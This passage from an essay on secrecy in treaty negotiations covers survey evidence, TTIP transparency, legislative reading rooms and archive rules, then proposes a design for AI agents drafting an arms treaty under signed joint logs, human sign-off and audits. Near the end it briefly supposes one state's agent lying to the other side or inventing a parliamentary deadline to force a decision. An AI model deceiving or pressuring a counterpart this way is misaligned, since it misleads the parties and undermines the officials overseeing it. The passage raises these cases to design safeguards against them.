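Closed talks lowered support for either agreement by about 20 percentage points compared with full openness, and by an average of about 16 points compared with the other two versions together. The "closed" version is the practice Wilson followed at Paris and Article 102 still permits. So the ordinary way of making treaties seems to reduce support for them, at least when somebody draws attention to it.

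The experiment can't show whether governments should accept that drawback. Respondents all rated a finished agreement with fixed terms, but the argument for closed talks is that open ones may produce worse terms or no agreement. Respondents also weren't asked about a middle option, such as closed talks that a parliamentary committee could follow.

Americans' reactions to secret negotiations depend partly on the reason a government gives for the secrecy. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) describes a survey experiment that varied the justification for secret talks on security and economic agreements. Respondents generally disliked secrecy. They found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

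An honest government may have to give a good reason for secrecy and a bad one together. In Putnam's account, secrecy makes agreement more likely largely because it keeps domestic opponents from mobilizing too early. Protecting an inspection limit from the other state is easier to defend, but it is a reason to hide the mandate, not drafts that the other state has already seen.

### Publishing half the texts

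The TTIP talks tested a compromise between closed and open negotiation. Critics accused the European Commission, which negotiates the EU's trade agreements, of secrecy. In November 2014 its trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, responded by putting most of the EU's negotiating texts online and reporting to civil society groups after each round. The protests still grew, with some 200,000 people demonstrating in Berlin in the fall of 2015, and the talks came to a standstill in September 2016.

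Heldt, who interviewed EU officials in January 2016, argues that partial publication made people more suspicious because it showed them that other texts were still secret. It also pushed some of the bargaining into informal channels, much as ministers in the EU Council moved theirs to lunches. But Heldt finds that partial publication strengthened the EU's bargaining position against the United States, even though American negotiators could also read the EU's opening texts. The Commission could say that reluctant member states left it no room to give way, which is Schelling's tactic of gaining bargaining power from being unable to concede.

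Researchers can't separate these effects from everything else that was happening by studying one failed negotiation. Many protesters objected to the proposed tribunals for foreign investors or feared for food safety, and might have marched whatever the Commission published. Heldt's remedy is for both sides to publish all their texts. Nobody tried this in the TTIP talks, but the German experiment gives it some support, since full publication raised approval of the trade agreement by about 12 points.

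### Letting a few legislators read

Legislators can check negotiators' work even when talks are closed to the public. Juhl and Hilpert describe a secure reading room in Brussels where elected representatives could examine many of the TTIP documents. The European Parliament has a strong claim to such access, because Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires that it be "immediately and fully informed" throughout a negotiation, and trade agreements need its approval. In 2012 it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which governments had negotiated since 2006, partly because the talks had been secret. Left-leaning members still complained afterwards that the Commission was selective about what it let them see.

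A reading room does less to reassure the public. Juhl and Hilpert suggest that voters dislike secret talks because nobody can warn them about bad clauses. A legislator who may read a text but not discuss it can't give that warning. The rules could let readers publish a short judgment without figures, such as "the inspection clause still doesn't meet the committee's conditions".

Access to the negotiating record also matters after a treaty is signed, because international law lets states consult it when the treaty's wording is unclear. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed tests of new kinds of space-based missile defense, and cited the classified negotiating record as support. The Senate had approved the treaty on a stricter reading. Because the Senate had access to the record, Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, was able to check the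 administration's claim, and in 1987 he concluded that the record didn't support it.

Every extra reader could also leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 readers and 87% with 200. A parliament can let many people read the drafts, since the other state already has them and the main danger is publicity, but very few people should see the mandate.

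### Opening the archives

Most diplomatic records become public only after decades. Britain normally releases them after 20 years. American agencies generally declassify records after 25 years, and the State Department is supposed to publish its official history of foreign policy within 30. All these rules have exceptions for material that could still do harm.

The waiting period runs from the date of the document, which doesn't suit long-lasting treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was in force until 2002, but the 25-year wait for a record from 1972 would have ended in 1997, when the United States and Russia were still arguing about what the treaty allowed. For a state's negotiating limits, the waiting period should start when the treaty ends. But some treaties have no end date, so an archivist should review the sealed material every ten years and publish whatever no longer matters.

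### An understanding without a text

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human.

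The first rule would cover an AI system that picks a single target for a drone, but the second might not if the strike were too small to count as major. An official describing an agreement from memory on television can't be expected to give its exact wording, but nobody else had published a draft.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI "always" under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the leaders' approaches to AI governance and reports Trump's warning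 that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Outsiders can't tell whether Xi agreed to Bessent's rule, agreed to something vaguer, or agreed but preferred not to publish it. Article 102 doesn't help them find out, because a government has nothing to register when a political understanding is only spoken. American law requires the government to write down binding oral agreements with other states, but any agreement here was probably never meant to be binding.

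The same two governments had done better two months earlier. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September, including a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Readers can at least hold China to that list. However, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while the Chinese list uses "AI".

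Logging every message between two AI agents wouldn't have recorded this understanding, because the leaders reached it in person. Rules for agents therefore also need to cover the people above them. When leaders or ministers settle something in private, each side should enter one sentence describing it in the joint log, and the agents should not draft anything based on it until the two sentences match.

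### Two agents draft an arms treaty

Suppose two states, A and B, let their agents draft a treaty that limits missiles near their border. A wants 12 inspections a year but would accept six. B offers three but would accept eight. Both would accept any number from six to eight, but neither knows this.

A keeps its full mandate in a national system that the agent can't reach. A authorizes the agent to go down to eight, and a minister must approve anything lower. If B breaks into the agent's files, it learns that A would accept eight but not that A would accept six. The agent's reasoning and its reports to the minister stay in A's own log. The minister's screen should show the exact clause from the joint log beside the agent's summary. B does the same.

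The joint log holds everything that both sides have seen: messages, drafts, withdrawn offers and agreed clauses. Each state's gateway signs each entry, and the two capitals exchange the latest hash every evening, so neither can change the previous day's entries without the other noticing. Whenever the agents settle a clause, they write down what it means. If "inspection" means a visit of up to 48 hours with a day's notice, the log should include that definition. The treaty can then provide that only these notes count in later arguments about its meaning, because a lawyer could probably find support for almost any reading among the thousands of abandoned drafts.

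An official from each state signs every settled clause before the agents move on. This protects each state from its own agent's mistakes and shows the other side that the offer is serious. *Exploring Covert Diplomacy in Peace Negotiations* (Kaya Uyar, 2025) found that in secret talks between democratic governments and rebel groups, rebel violence fell significantly when senior officials led the talks, but not when the government sent low-level representatives. Governments can disown a junior envoy if the talks leak, so rebels have less reason to trust one. Governments may also send senior officials only when peace is already close, which would make their presence look more effective than it is. Still, an AI agent would be even easier to disown than a junior envoy, because its government could blame a software fault.

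| Part of the record | Who keeps it | Who at home may read it during the talks | When it opens: arms treaty | When it opens: trade agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, reasoning and reports | Each state alone | Ministers, the chief negotiator and two legislators from opposing parties | Ten years after the treaty ends | Ten years after the agreement ends |
| Messages and drafts | Joint log, with a copy in each capital | A closed committee of legislators as well | When the treaty ends | Five years after signing |
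| Opening positions | Each state, then the joint log | The same committee | With the drafts | At the start of the talks, if both publish |
| Final text and notes on its meaning | Joint log, then the UN | The same committee | At signing | Before legislators vote |

These periods are judgments rather than findings. The trade drafts open sooner because trade agreements affect many people directly and the German respondents clearly valued openness about them. The 6 to 12 months that Cafiero and colleagues propose would be too short for either set of drafts. If the talks fail, there is no signing or treaty from which to count the period, so both states should agree at the outset on a fixed date, perhaps 15 years after the last session, with the same review every ten years of what must stay closed.

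The legislators should read the drafts at set points, such as the end of each chapter, rather than as they arrive. They have to approve the treaty, so A's government gains from learning early that they would reject six inspections. The public should know from the start that the talks are under way, what they cover and why they are closed. This is only modest openness, and the surveys suggest that many people would want more.

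### Auditing when nobody stands above both states

No one can order states A and B to hand over their logs, as a regulator can with two firms, so the states would have to divide the auditing between them.

Each state can audit its own agent. An examiner with security clearance, answering to the legislature instead of the foreign ministry, can compare the mandate with the agreed clauses and the agent's reports with the joint log. This covers faults that hurt the state's own citizens, such as an agent giving up inspections unnecessarily. It doesn't protect B if A's agent lied to it, because A's examiner works for A.

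The two states could set up a commission, with equal numbers from each, to handle disputes about the joint log. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, to deal privately with questions about their arms agreements. Such a commission can deadlock because it has no neutral member, but many disputes about a log are simple enough for software to settle. If Dean's conversation had been in a signed joint log, the commission could have checked the number in minutes.

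An international organization could hold a sealed third copy. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, argue that such bodies sometimes help states cooperate by keeping secrets. A state may have evidence that another is breaking the rules but fear that publishing it would expose an informant or reveal which telephone is tapped. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program, and kept them to itself. A state risks less by sharing its evidence if an organization can receive it in confidence, act on it and keep it from spreading, a role Carnegie and Carson compare to a bank vault.

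Carnegie and Carson's theory concerns evidence of broken rules, and states would find it harder to hand over a negotiation record. The United States could choose whether to share what it knew about Pakistan, but a state that deposited its whole mandate would reveal its own weaknesses in advance. The organization receiving it would have staff from many countries, and foreign intelligence services would certainly attack its computers. Carnegie and Carson also warn that states choose which secrets to share, which gives well-informed states extra influence. The vault is better suited to the joint log, which contains only what A and B have already shown each other, and to the hashes of their private records.

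Those hashes would let A answer a later accusation by revealing only the relevant page of its mandate. Suppose B claims that A's agent invented a parliamentary deadline to force a quick decision. A could show the commission the dated instruction that mentioned the deadline, and the hash would prove that A hadn't written it afterwards. It wouldn't prove that the deadline was real, but B could check that against the parliament's public calendar. If A refused to reveal the page, nobody could compel it to, and B could only draw its own conclusions and use them in the next negotiation.
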